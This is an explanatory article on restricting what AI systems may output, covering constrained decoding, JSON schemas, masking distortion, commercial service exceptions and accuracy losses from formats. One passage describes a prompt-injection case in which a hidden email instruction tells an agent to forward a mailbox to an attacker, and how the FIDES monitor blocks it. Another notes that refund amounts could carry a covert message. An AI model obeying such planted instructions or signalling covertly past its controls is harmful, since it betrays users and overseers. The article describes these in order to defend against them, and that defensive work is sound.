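# Restricting what an AI system may output or do, instead of its tasks and inputs

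## Specifying an AI system by what it may output

An output restriction is a rule that fixes which outputs of an AI system may take effect, whatever task a user sets and whatever text the system reads. Examples include a bank's chatbot that can answer only with one of forty prepared replies, a coding assistant whose commands first go through a program that blocks file deletion, and a chatbot behind a filter that blocks instructions for making weapons. Engineers mostly use output restrictions so that other software can read what the model produces. The restrictions may also matter for safety, because they let a developer say something definite about a system that is otherwise hard to specify.

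### Why tasks and inputs are hard to list

Some proposals would have developers state the bounds within which a system operates and then show that it stays within them. *Affirmative safety* (2024) suggests that regulators could require formal proof of safe behaviour within "provable capability bounds", and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a quantitative guarantee that can cover all inputs, relative to a mathematical model of the world. An older version of the idea comes from automated driving, where engineers define an operational design domain, the conditions (roads, speeds, weather) in which they designed the car to behave properly. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed doing the same for AI in general. Khlaaf argued that nobody can evaluate the risk of a general model without a defined domain, because the model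 has too many applications, each with its own risks.

The tasks and inputs of a single-purpose tool are fairly easy to specify. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026), a preprint about policing, gives the example of software that estimates whether someone will reoffend. Its developers fix the task in advance, and the tool takes defined inputs and returns a score, so they can calculate its error rate and find the cases where it fails. A large language model has "no defined operational scope". It will attempt any task that a person can put into words, and a new application takes about as much effort as writing the prompt. The same model can draft an email, summarise a witness statement and triage a safeguarding referral. Its inputs are at least as hard to define, because they can be any text.

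A developer can still promise something about part of the inputs. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a system is safe when authorised employees use it with text-only inputs from internal data sources. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) offers a statistical certificate that the probability of failure across a specified domain of inputs is at or below a preset limit. Neither promise applies to inputs outside its domain, so the certificate also needs a detector to flag them. Detecting these inputs is hard if members of the public can type whatever they like.

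A rule about outputs is attractive because it need not mention the input. A system that can output only "yes" or "no" will output one of the two whether it receives a polite question, a hostile one or a page of random characters.

### From tokens to effects

A language model reads and produces text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Ordinary software called the decoder then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Meta's Llama-3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), so ten steps allow about 10^51 different sequences.

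The way a decoder picks tokens visibly changes the output. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this with one model and the prompt "Once upon a time". A decoder that always takes the most probable token continues with a young girl in a small village, while one that samples more freely continues with rivers running backwards and fish learning to fly. Because tokens are chosen outside the model, a developer can add a rule at that step. Constrained decoding does this by removing, at each step, every token that would break a given grammar.

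An AI system's output takes effect through an interpreter, which can be a program, a machine or a person. The interpreter is the reader in a chat window and mostly software in an agent. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the agent arrangement in detail. The developer gives the model a description of the available tools, which are functions such as searching a mailbox or sending a message, and the arguments each one accepts. The model then produces either an answer in prose or a tool call, which is a request to run one of those functions with particular arguments. Both are strings of tokens. The application tells them apart by their structure and controls whether the function runs.

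In an agent loop, software runs the model, performs the action it requests, appends the result to the conversation and runs the model again, repeating until the model produces a final answer. In the formal model of Costa and colleagues, a tool takes the current contents of a datastore and some strings, and returns a changed datastore and a result. The effect of a tool call therefore depends on the tool and the current data as well as the strings. For example, a request to delete "report" could destroy a year's work or do nothing, depending on which files exist.

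Whether an output is a statement or an action also depends on what interprets it. "Approve 200" is only a remark in a log file, but it becomes a payment if it reaches the accounts department's software. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) points out that an output can run as a program even if nobody wrote it as one. The paper draws partly on security research in which attackers made a machine compute through behaviour its designers never intended.

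### The permitted set

An output is a finite string over an alphabet Σ, which may consist of characters or tokens, and Σ* is the set of all such strings. Every output restriction specifies a subset P of Σ*, the permitted set, and holds if every output that takes effect belongs to P. *ChopChop* (2025), a framework for constrained decoding, defines a constraint this way, as a test that accepts some set of strings. Amer and colleagues instead define a "policy" as the set of forbidden outputs, and the permitted set is what remains.

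Listing the outputs a system may produce is equivalent in theory to listing those it may not, but the two methods treat unanticipated outputs differently. A list of permitted outputs blocks them, while a list of forbidden outputs lets them through.

An agent's set of allowed outputs can change from one step to the next. *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) writes A(h) for the action strings that fit the grammar after a history h, meaning everything that has happened so far. For example, a tool for reading attachments might become available only once a message is open. The rule stays the same, but anyone who can influence the history can influence which outputs the rule allows, so the claim that a restriction holds "whatever the input" needs some care here.

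### Form, action and content

An online shop might use a general language model as a refund assistant. The model reads a customer's complaint and the order record, and it may output only a decision (approve, deny, or escalate to an employee) and a refund amount from 0 to 200 whole euros. That makes 3 × 201 = 603 permitted outputs. In a second version, the assistant may add a free-text note of up to 200 characters, which the shop sends to the customer. If the note can use the 95 printable characters of plain English text, the number of permitted outputs has almost 400 digits.

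The rules for the decision and the amount restrict only the form of the output. Developers usually write such rules as a grammar or as an output schema, which describes the fields an output must have and the type of value each may hold. The decoder can enforce them during generation, so that "maybe" or "1,000 euros" never appears. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* says these methods produce well-formed outputs "by construction", but a well-formed output can still make no sense as a decision. The schema as described permits "deny, 150 euros", for example. A tighter rule that fixes the amount at 0 unless the decision is "approve" would leave 203 outputs, but it still wouldn't check whether the customer deserves the money.

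A developer can restrict a system's actions by writing an action vocabulary, which lists the operations the system may request and the arguments each accepts, and enforcing it when the system requests an operation, before the operation runs. The shop's payment program might refund only the card that paid for the order, and refuse any amount above the price. An output schema alone cannot express the price limit, because the price is in the order record. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) describes a business architecture of this type, in which code filters the available actions by permission, so unauthorised actions stay off the list regardless of how the model behaves.

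The check can also be a monitor, a program that observes each action before the system performs it and can stop it. Costa and colleagues built one, called FIDES, for agents that read untrusted material. Suppose a user asks for a summary of recent emails, and one contains a hidden instruction to forward the mailbox to an attacker. FIDES labels that email as untrusted and blocks the agent from sending anything to an outside address while it is working with untrusted text. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack of this kind in AgentDojo, a public benchmark. Practical attacks succeeded against every design they tested, including FIDES, when the policy checks were off, so the protection evidently came from the check at execution.

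The customer's note is harder to restrict. The shop wants it to contain no insults, no promises the shop cannot keep and no details of other customers, and rules about which characters may appear in which order cannot express these requirements. A content restriction forbids outputs because of their meaning or use. A content filter enforces the restriction with a program, often a trained classifier, that judges the finished text and either blocks it or lets it pass. Such filters block some harmless text and pass some text they should have blocked. Amer and colleagues distinguish several things that people may want judged: whether a statement is true, what a text would do if a machine ran it, and what it would lead a recipient to do.

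Amer and colleagues class a list of banned phrases as a restriction on form, even though its author chose the phrases for their meaning, because a simple program can check for them by reading the string once. The program will enforce the list perfectly, but a writer can get past it by rephrasing.

The same kind of rule can be enforced in different places. A decoder can enforce an action vocabulary, written as a grammar, by restricting the model to valid function names and parameters. A parser can instead check the form of the output after generation and reject what doesn't fit. The location determines what information is available to the check. The decoder has the text so far, the execution point has the requested operation and the current state of the shop's records, and the filter has a finished text whose meaning it must estimate.

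### A restricted general model is not a narrow model

From outside, the refund assistant resembles the narrow tools that Relins and Birks describe, because it takes in a complaint and returns a decision. But a narrow model is trained for one task, such as scoring reoffending risk or matching faces, and can do only that task even without the software around it. Constrained decoding restricts a general model's output, and *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) notes that the technique needs no change to the model or even to the prompt. Without the refund schema, the same model can still write essays, code or a letter to the customer's lawyer.

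The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines a system as general-purpose if it is based on a general-purpose model, so the refund assistant would qualify despite being limited to 603 outputs. Relins and Birks give a reason for this view, arguing that learned bias and fluent rationalisation belong to the model and carry over into every product built on it, including products whose packaging makes them look narrow. The post *bounded ai might be viable*, written at Convergence Analysis, takes nearly the opposite view. It focuses on the joint system of model, filters and human oversight, because that system's capabilities determine the effects people care about.

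Both views are partly right. The payment program will never pay out 5,000 euros, however capable the model is, and that is a fact about the joint system. But if the model treats complaints in broken English as less credible, this bias can still lead it to output "deny". The restriction does make the bias easier to detect. Relins and Birks object partly that nobody can calculate error rates for free-text judgements or compare them between groups of people. The shop can do both, because it has only three possible decisions and a refund policy to check them against. The rates would hold only for complaints like the ones it tested, since the inputs are still unrestricted.

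*bounded ai might be viable* adds that measures wrapped around a model work only if the model lacks the abilities needed to get around them. This condition seems easy to meet for the first version of the assistant, as long as the payment program has no flaws and reads only the two fields. It may be harder to meet for the version with the note, because a person sees the text.

### Computing, communicating, bringing about

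A general argument that output restrictions narrow very little treats three questions as one, though they can have different answers for the same system. The argument is that any set with at least two members can serve as a code, so a system that may output often enough can spell out any message. If other software stores the system's outputs and feeds them back, a small set of symbols may also be enough to carry out any algorithm. By this argument, the refund schema barely restricts the system.

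Restricting a model's output does not necessarily limit what it can compute. The word "deny" could result from a glance at the complaint or from a long chain of reasoning about consumer law, and a reader could not tell which from the output. The format may still lead to worse answers if the model needs to write out intermediate steps and the schema has no field for them.

The size of the permitted set limits how much the model can communicate. An output's capacity, the most information it can carry, is the base-2 logarithm of that size, which is a little over 9 bits for 603 outputs. Somebody who knew the code could still slowly read a message in the amounts of a day's refunds, even without cents. With the note, the capacity of each output is more than a hundred times higher.

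How much limiting the outputs also limits what the system can bring about depends far more on the interpreter than on the number of bits. If the first version is connected to the payment program, it can cost the shop at most 200 euros per request, though ten thousand wrong approvals could cost two million euros. If the same 603 outputs were connected to the controls of a chemical plant, a single "approve" might do much more damage.

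## Constrained decoding and output schemas

While the refund assistant is generating one of its 603 permitted outputs, the decoder must determine which next tokens can still lead from the partial string to a permitted output. Constrained decoding does this with the methods that programming tools use to check the syntax of code.

### From schema to mask

The developer first writes a schema, usually in JSON Schema, a notation for describing JSON data. JSON is a text format where curly brackets enclose named fields. The refund assistant's schema has two fields, "decision" and "amount", and a typical output is `{"decision":"approve","amount":35}`.

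Software then compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for building strings. One rule might define an output as an opening bracket, the decision field, a comma, the amount field and a closing bracket. Another might define a decision as "approve", "deny" or "escalate". Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, its documentation for developers who use Claude, describes this step. Compiling slows the first request with a new schema, so Anthropic keeps the compiled grammar for 24 hours after its last use.

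The grammar in turn becomes an automaton, an abstract machine that reads a string one character at a time. Its state after each character determines which characters may come next and whether the string may end there. For example, after `{"decision":"d`, the only character allowed next is "e".

Tokens don't always match the units of the grammar. "Approve" may be a single token or two, "app" and "rove". The software therefore tests a token by running all its characters through the automaton from the current state. The token passes if the resulting text is still the beginning of at least one permitted string. Testing a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens from scratch at every step would be slow, so current tools do much of this work before generation starts (Alpay and Senturk, 2026, *Attention Meets Reachability*).

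Let y be the text so far, p(v | y) the probability that the model assigns to token v, and M(y) the set of tokens that pass the test. The decoder replaces p with

q(v | y) = p(v | y) / Z(y) if v is in M(y), and q(v | y) = 0 otherwise,

where Z(y) is the total probability of the tokens in M(y). Dividing by Z(y) makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1 and keeps their ratios the same. Engineers call this masking. Ma and Hu (2025), in *Logically Constrained Decoding*, set out the whole loop: run the model, get the allowed tokens from the parser, remove the others, pick a token, append it, update the parser, and repeat until the model produces the token that ends the text. The model runs only once per token.

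Suppose a customer complains about a broken lamp, and the model would normally begin its reply with "I'm sorry to hear that". The mask removes "I" and every other token that does not start with the opening bracket. The schema fixes the output up to `{"decision":"`. At that point the model might assign 0.45 to "approve", 0.15 to "deny", 0.05 to "escalate", 0.25 to "maybe" and 0.10 to other forbidden tokens. The probabilities of the three permitted words sum to Z = 0.65, and dividing by Z raises them to about 0.69, 0.23 and 0.08.

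If the decoder picks "approve", the next free choice is the amount. Suppose the model writes numbers one digit at a time. After "2", any digit or the closing bracket may follow. After "20", only another 0 or the bracket may follow. After "25", only the bracket may follow, because no permitted three-digit amount starts with 25. After the bracket, the mask permits only the token that ends the output.

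A developer needs the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary to mask tokens during decoding. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) therefore ruled out commercial services such as OpenAI's, which did not give customers those probabilities. Anthropic now does the masking itself, and the customer only has to send a schema.

### What regular expressions, grammars and schemas can express

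A regular expression is a pattern made from characters, alternatives and repetition. The pattern for the amount could be `0|[1-9][0-9]?|1[0-9][0-9]|200`, which covers zero, the numbers from 1 to 99, the numbers from 100 to 199, and 200. An automaton with a fixed number of states can check text against any regular expression. Regular expressions can describe dates, postcodes and every finite list, including all 603 outputs of the refund assistant. They can also describe the tighter version with 203 outputs, where only an approval can have an amount above 0. The decision comes first, so the automaton can be in one state after "approve" and in another after "deny".

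A finite automaton cannot check unlimited nesting because it has a fixed number of states. To check that every opening bracket has a matching closing one, a machine must keep count of the open brackets, and deep enough nesting will exceed any fixed memory. A context-free grammar can express this requirement because its rules can refer to themselves. In one of Alpay and Senturk's examples, a rule puts an "a" before and a "b" after its own previous output, which gives ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. Checking a string against such a grammar takes a pushdown automaton, which is a finite automaton with a stack, an unlimited memory where only the top item is accessible.

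Context-free grammars cover the syntax of JSON and most of the syntax of programming languages. They cannot require a program to declare each variable before using it, because that rule depends on matching names of any length in different parts of the program.

The way a developer writes a grammar affects its speed but not the mask. Alpay and Senturk prove that two grammars permitting the same strings allow the same tokens at every step. They also give a pair of such grammars in which one needs a constant amount of work per token, while the other needs work that grows with the square of the text's length if the software tracks every possible way to parse the text.

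JSON Schema is mainly a more convenient way to specify allowed outputs, and what it can express depends on the features a service supports. If the fields are fixed and nested to a fixed depth, a very long regular expression could describe the same outputs. A recursive schema needs a stack to keep track of the nesting. OpenAI's *Structured outputs*, the documentation for models up to GPT-5.6, includes a recursive schema in which each element of a web page can contain further elements of the same type.

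None of these notations can refer to facts outside the string, such as the price of the lamp. To work around this, the shop could use ordinary code to read the price and write a new schema for each complaint, with the price as the highest amount allowed. Ma and Hu replace the parser with a program that tracks a chess game. Before each of the model's moves, the program works out which moves are legal in the current position, and the mask allows only tokens that begin or continue one of them. In principle, this works for any rule, as long as software can tell from a partial output which tokens could still lead to a permitted output. Ma and Hu say it is not obvious how to determine this for rules in general.

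### How masking distorts probabilities

The mask checks whether a token can lead to a valid output, but not how likely the model is to produce one after that token. Suppose a model starts with A (probability 0.6) or B (0.4) and, without a mask, reaches a valid ending with probability 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B. The unmasked model then produces a valid output starting with A 6% of the time and one starting with B 36% of the time, so A's share of its valid outputs is 0.06 / 0.42, or about 14%.

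If a model chooses between two letters and gives A a probability of 60%, masking can leave that probability unchanged even when 90% of the continuations after A are invalid. The first mask removes neither letter because both can lead to a valid output. If the decoder picks A, the second mask removes the invalid continuations and scales up the probabilities of the rest to a total of 1. A then always leads to a valid output, and the decoder still picks it 60% of the time because neither mask lowers its original probability.

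Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, derive the probability that masking gives a whole valid output. It is the model's own probability for that output, divided by Z at each step:

q(output) = p(output) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ).

For A this is 0.06 / 0.1 = 0.6, and for B it is 0.36 / 0.9 = 0.4. Masking thus boosts an output most when the model had put most of its probability on continuations that the mask removed.

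The effect can be much larger than in this example. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider a rule that allows only 17 five-digit binary strings, the 16 that start with 1 and 00000. A model that picks digits at random should produce each of these equally often, but masking makes half of its outputs 00000, because the first digit is 0 half the time and the mask then forces the rest to be 0.

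The refund assistant can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a customer paid 250 euros and the model, writing one digit at a time, would otherwise refund the full price. After "25" it gives nearly all its probability to 0, but the mask removes every digit and leaves the closing bracket. The output is a refund of 25 euros, which is permitted but which the unmasked model would almost never have produced.

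Constrained decoding preserves the relative probabilities of the allowed tokens at any single step, but generally not those of whole outputs. Ma and Hu's description of it as "minimally invasive", in that it keeps all legal behaviour with the same relative probabilities, therefore generally holds only for single steps. Alpay and Senturk prove that masking matches the correct probabilities at a given step only if every allowed token has the same chance of leading to a valid output.

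The distortion is small when the model already follows the format, since Z is close to 1 throughout. Anthropic automatically adds a description of the expected format to the prompt, which should reduce the distortion. Other studies have also measured losses in accuracy when a format is required, but Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of these losses to differences in prompts and formats.

### Corrections and their cost

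An exact correction exists in theory. At each step, the decoder would multiply the probability of each allowed token by the chance that the unmasked model would finish with a valid output after picking that token. In the example, A gets 0.6 × 0.1 and B gets 0.4 × 0.9, which rescale to the correct 14% and 86%. But the chance of finishing validly is a sum over all possible continuations, and *GrammarRL* (2026) says that computing it exactly is generally impractical.

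The simplest way to get the right probabilities is rejection sampling, which runs the model without a mask and discards invalid outputs until a valid one appears. With A and B this takes about 2.4 attempts on average, because 42% of attempts succeed. If only one attempt in a million succeeds, it takes a million attempts on average, which is impractical. No fixed number of attempts guarantees a valid output.

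ASAp, a method from 2024, samples repeatedly, records which beginnings of outputs led to dead ends, and lowers their probability in later attempts, according to Özgü and colleagues. In their tests on small grammars for logical formulas, plain masking averaged 2.97 seconds per output and ASAp averaged 16.62. On four database queries, the averages were 3.86 and 80.44 seconds, even though the researchers had to simplify a grammar so that ASAp would finish.

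Özgü and colleagues' own method, SHIM, learns in advance. For each grammar, they generate 1,000 outputs without a mask and record whether each one is valid. A small model then learns to use the parser's current state, the partly written word and the candidate token to estimate the chance that the output will end up valid. During generation, the decoder multiplies each allowed token's probability by this estimate. SHIM never brings back a token that the mask has removed, so the output is still certain to fit the grammar.

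In the revised version of their paper, Özgü and colleagues report that, averaged across grammars, the best variants of SHIM reduced the distortion to between a fifth and a quarter of what masking alone caused. They measured distortion by KL divergence, a standard way to quantify how far one probability distribution is from another. Every variant took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, while online methods such as ASAp took up to 20 times as long.

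In the first version of the paper, one SHIM variant did worse than plain masking on 3 of 14 formula grammars and one of four database queries. The comparison with ASAp may also be a little unfair to ASAp, because Özgü and colleagues stopped it after 100 samples per grammar to limit computation, and it is meant to improve with more samples. A developer has to refit SHIM for each new grammar or model. This takes minutes, which is fine for a schema that stays the same for months but awkward for one that ordinary code generates anew for each complaint.

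*GrammarRL* trains the language model itself under the mask. The model generates outputs that fit the grammar, receives a reward for each complete output, and is penalized for drifting too far from its original behaviour. This could teach it to avoid bad but valid outputs such as the 25-euro refund. The method requires access to the model's weights and a way to score outputs, and it aims to raise the score rather than match the original model's probabilities.

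### What the guarantee covers

Masking is attractive because it guarantees that any output finishing with the end token belongs to the permitted set, and all of these methods except rejection sampling keep that guarantee. Alpay and Senturk prove it by showing that every token the decoder picks leaves a text that begins some permitted string, and that the decoder can pick the end token only if the text is already a permitted string. The guarantee holds regardless of the prompt or the quality of the model, as long as the software compiles the schema correctly.

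Constrained decoding guarantees a valid format only for outputs that finish. OpenAI says that in its older JSON mode, which requires valid JSON but no particular schema, the model may produce whitespace until it reaches the token limit if the prompt doesn't ask for JSON. JSON allows any amount of whitespace between its parts, so no single token breaks the rules.

Constrained decoding does not guarantee that a finished output is correct. In Ma and Hu's chess experiment, nine open models played 900 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at five difficulty settings, without a mask to block illegal moves. They attempted an illegal move in 897 games and lost the other three without attempting one. In another 900 games with the mask, they made no illegal moves but lost 898 games and drew two.

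A schema can encourage false outputs. OpenAI warns that the model will always try to fill in the schema, which can lead to made-up values when the input is unrelated. If someone sends the shop a poem, the refund assistant still has to output a decision and an amount. It can reasonably choose "escalate", but it would have no reasonable choice if the schema allowed only "approve" and "deny".

The guarantee also doesn't restrict how the output is used. The first example in Anthropic's documentation takes an email and extracts the sender's name, address, the plan they are interested in and whether they asked for a demonstration. A sales team could use this schema to arrange meetings, but a fraudster could also use it to compile a list of targets. A schema doesn't fix the task either. One that permits only "yes" and "no" works equally well for asking whether an invoice is overdue and whether a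 compound is poisonous. This is a serious limitation for anyone hoping to use output restrictions in place of a list of permitted tasks.

A single free-text field lets the model output most of what the schema was meant to exclude. In JSON, such a field can hold almost any sequence of characters, and the mask does little more than require special codes for line breaks and quotation marks within the text. The model can write an apology, a threat or a computer program there. Anthropic's example of a travel planner has a free-text "summary" field and a free-text list of "next steps", so the schema permits practically any answer that an ordinary chatbot could give.

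The refund assistant's note has the same problem, though to a lesser degree because the note can only hold so much text. The shop could have the assistant choose from a list of prepared notes instead. OpenAI accepts up to 1,000 listed values in a schema, which is probably enough for letters about refunds, though a customer with an unusual complaint would get a less helpful reply.

### Exceptions in current services

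Commercial services do not always return an output that fits the schema. The model may refuse a request for safety reasons, and both OpenAI and Anthropic let the refusal override the schema. OpenAI puts the refusal in a separate field. Anthropic marks it with a stop reason but still returns the status code for success, so a program that checks only the status code could mistake a refusal for an answer.

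An output can also stop too early because it reaches the token limit or, as OpenAI notes for its JSON mode, because a content filter interrupts generation. Suppose the refund assistant's output breaks off at `"amount":20`, just before the last digit of 200. A strict parser will reject the fragment because the closing bracket is missing, but a program that tries to repair broken JSON might add the bracket and refund 20 euros.

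Anthropic documents another exception that is easier to miss. When a schema lists permitted text values, the output may capitalise them differently, usually in the first letter of a word after a space. A schema that lists "escalate to employee" could thus produce "escalate to Employee", with no error and an ordinary stop reason. The service therefore permits slightly more values than the developer listed. Anthropic recommends ignoring case when comparing values.

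Services also support only part of JSON Schema, and they differ in which part.

| Feature | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive schemas | No | Yes |
| Minimum and maximum for numbers | No | Yes, except in fine-tuned models |
| Regular expressions for text | Simple ones | Yes, except in fine-tuned models |
| Limits on the length of lists | Only a minimum of 0 or 1 | Yes, except in fine-tuned models |
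| Optional fields | Up to 24 per request | No, but a field can have an empty value |

Fine-tuned models are ones that a customer has trained further. Both companies return an error if a schema uses an unsupported feature. With Anthropic, the shop cannot state that the amount lies between 0 and 200, but it can list all 201 numbers. The 200-character limit on the note is harder to express, because Anthropic rejects length limits for text and may reject patterns with large repetition ranges. Databricks, a data company that serves models from several developers, does not enforce length and size limits, according to its documentation, *Structured outputs*. A schema can also be too complex, because Anthropic stops compiling after 180 seconds.

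The shop can deal with nearly all of these exceptions by having the payment program check each output again and act only if it is complete and matches one of the 603 permitted combinations. The restriction on what takes effect then depends on a few lines of the shop's own code, and the main benefit of constrained decoding is fewer failed attempts.

The grammar also applies to only part of what the model writes. Many current models produce reasoning, which Anthropic calls thinking, before the final answer. Anthropic leaves this text unconstrained so that the model can reason freely and still answer in the required format. It also advises against adding a schema field for step-by-step reasoning, because the model may refuse to fill it in. If a developer stores the thinking or passes it to another program, it is also an output, but the schema does not restrict it.

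## Does a restricted format reduce what a model can solve?

Some complaints take many steps of reasoning to resolve. Suppose the shop lets customers swap one item for several, or several for one, and later swap those again. To decide whether a broken lamp traces back to an order that is still under warranty, the refund assistant has to follow links through the exchange records. If it may write only a decision and an amount, it must do this without writing down intermediate steps. Computer scientists have proved limits on what a model can compute this way, and several recent studies have measured how much accuracy real models lose.

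### The limit on immediate answers

The exchange records form a directed graph, a set of points joined by one-way links. Graph reachability is the problem of deciding whether any route leads from one given point to another. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses it as an example of a problem that a model probably can't solve in general if a grammar lets it output only the answer.

Large language models are transformers, networks that pass the text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Each layer works on all positions of the text at once, so a longer text adds parallel work but no layers. Banerjee and colleagues prove that if the set of permitted outputs is finite, such a model can solve only yes-or-no problems in a class called TC0.

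TC0 contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. A circuit is a network of gates that each do one simple operation, and its depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output. The number of gates may grow with, for example, the square or cube of the input's length, but the depth must stay the same. The gates can include threshold gates, which output 1 if enough of their inputs are 1. A huge team of simple processors could solve each problem in TC0 in a fixed number of rounds, however long the input is. Multiplying and dividing very long numbers are both in TC0.

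Reachability doesn't seem to be solvable in a fixed number of rounds. The usual parallel method first finds all pairs of points that are one link apart, then those up to two links apart, then four, and so on. It takes about 10 rounds for a thousand points and about 20 for a million, so any fixed number eventually becomes too small. A better method might exist, but reachability is one of the hardest problems in a class called NL, so a fixed-depth method would mean that TC0 and NL are the same class. Most complexity theorists believe they differ, though nobody has proved it.

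The theorem also assumes "log precision", meaning the number of bits in each of the model's internal numbers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Real models use a fixed 16 or 32 bits. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) object that earlier proofs of the TC0 limit let the model add many numbers exactly and round only the total, whereas real hardware rounds after every addition. They prove a stricter limit for models with a fixed number of bits and rounding after every addition. If such a model answers at once, it can't solve parity (telling whether a string of bits contains an even number of 1s) for strings of every length. With log precision and the same rounding, they prove the TC0 limit for fixed-point numbers but leave open whether it holds for floating-point numbers, which real models use.

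All of these limits concern inputs of unlimited length. A model with enough layers might answer correctly for every graph of 50 points, and the theorem doesn't predict the size at which a particular model starts to fail. The theorem also applies to the version of the refund assistant with a 200-character note, because the set of permitted outputs is still finite, even though a model could fit a few steps of reasoning into 200 characters.

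Li and colleagues show that, in theory, writing out a few steps doesn't expand the set of problems a model can solve, even if the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the input's length. For example, ten steps with two options each have only 1,024 possible outcomes, and a circuit can check them all in parallel.

### Room to reason before the answer

Writing out intermediate steps helps a model because each new token takes another pass through all the layers, and that pass can build on the tokens already written. Li and colleagues prove that a model of fixed depth can simulate any circuit with T gates in T written steps, by computing one gate per step and writing down its value.

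They also tested this on small transformers trained from scratch. In one task, a model reads a long series of shuffles of five objects and has to work out the combined result. Without written steps, the models mostly got about 20% right, which is no better than guessing one of five. Models that wrote down the result after each shuffle learned the task well. A control group saw the same intermediate results during training but could not write them before answering. It did worse than the group that could, so the extra information in the training data doesn't explain the whole difference.

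Banerjee and colleagues use a similar result about Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A model of fixed depth can imitate t steps of any Turing machine by writing t tokens. They prove that a grammar can permit this and still control the answer. Their wider grammar requires a string of reasoning followed by an answer that the original grammar permits. In the proof, the reasoning is any sequence of symbols that record what the machine does at each step. The model regains the computational power it lost under the original grammar, and its answer still belongs to the original permitted set. The proof constructs a suitable model for each Turing machine, so it doesn't show that an ordinary trained model will use the reasoning tokens well.

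Their practical method, also called CRANE, lets the model write freely until it produces an opening marker such as `<<`, then applies the grammar until the closing marker. Banerjee and colleagues tested it on GSM-Symbolic, a set of math word problems in which the answer is a formula, and on FOLIO, where the model translates 203 passages into formal logic. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of their twelve comparisons.

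| Model and test | Grammar from the start | Free reasoning, no grammar | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GSM-Symbolic | 29 | 29 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GSM-Symbolic | 13 | 21 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, GSM-Symbolic | 42 | 42 | 45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, FOLIO | 39 | 32 | 46 |

Across nine models on GSM-Symbolic, CRANE beat free reasoning by 2 to 10 points and beat applying a grammar from the start by 3 to 18. These gains combine two effects, since CRANE gives the model room to reason and also prevents many badly formed formulas. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 18% of the formulas were invalid after free reasoning without a grammar, which probably hid much of the benefit of reasoning. The FOLIO result is also weak evidence for the theorem, because the grammar in that test already allowed the model to reason in comments.

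CRANE makes the format slightly less certain, because the model has to produce the opening marker itself. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 94% of the formulas were valid, compared with 99% when a grammar constrained the output from the start.

### The dispute over format and accuracy

Most later studies of this question respond to *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which tested five models on the same tasks in plain language and in structured formats such as JSON. On school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 76% right in plain text but 49% when the prompt specified a JSON schema. Meta's Llama 3 8B fell from 75% to 49%. On classification tasks such as choosing one of 49 diagnoses, JSON mode did about as well as plain text and sometimes better, perhaps because it ruled out irrelevant answers.

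Part of the harm came from the order of the fields. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of several words. GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in every response, so the reasoning came too late to affect the answer. This is close to the situation in the theorem. The loss was much smaller when Tam and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-4o mini, with a schema that OpenAI's service enforced. Accuracy was 3 points lower than in plain text on the mathematics problems and 3 points higher on the last-letter task.

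Small models can lose far more accuracy. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three models with fewer than 3 billion parameters on simple generated problems. When the prompt merely asked for JSON, 61.5% of outputs were valid and 19.7% had the correct answer. Enforcing a schema with only an answer field raised validity to 100% but lowered accuracy to 11.0%. The practical loss was smaller, because only 12.0% of the outputs without enforcement were both correct and in JSON that a program could use.

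Ray's calendar test is more worrying for a developer because a format check would miss the errors. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Every output fitted the schema with or without enforcement, but enforcing the schema reduced the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%. Almost all the errors were wrong durations. For example, the model booked 180 minutes for a requested 30-minute meeting, and a calendar program would accept that entry.

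*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of masking by comparing free answers, answers to a prompt that requested a format, and answers to the same prompt with masking. In six open models, the request lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average and masking lowered it by 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, 36 already showed it without masking.

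The formats that Lee and colleagues used left room for reasoning before the answer, so the theorem cannot explain this loss. Their data suggest that models reason differently when they answer in a structured format. Structured outputs were usually shorter than free ones, and correct answers were most likely to become wrong where the length had changed most. Letting the model answer freely and then convert its answer in a second pass raised accuracy by 6.8 points on average. Hidden thinking before the answer raised it by 9.2 points, though it significantly lowered accuracy in 11 of 72 comparisons.

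Three of the four commercial models in the study did almost as well or better when the prompt requested a format. But when the service enforced XML, the mathematics accuracy of one of the three, GPT-5.4 nano, fell by 59 points because it filled the answer field with statements that it would solve the problem instead of solving it. The model had apparently learned to work with enforced JSON but not with other enforced formats.

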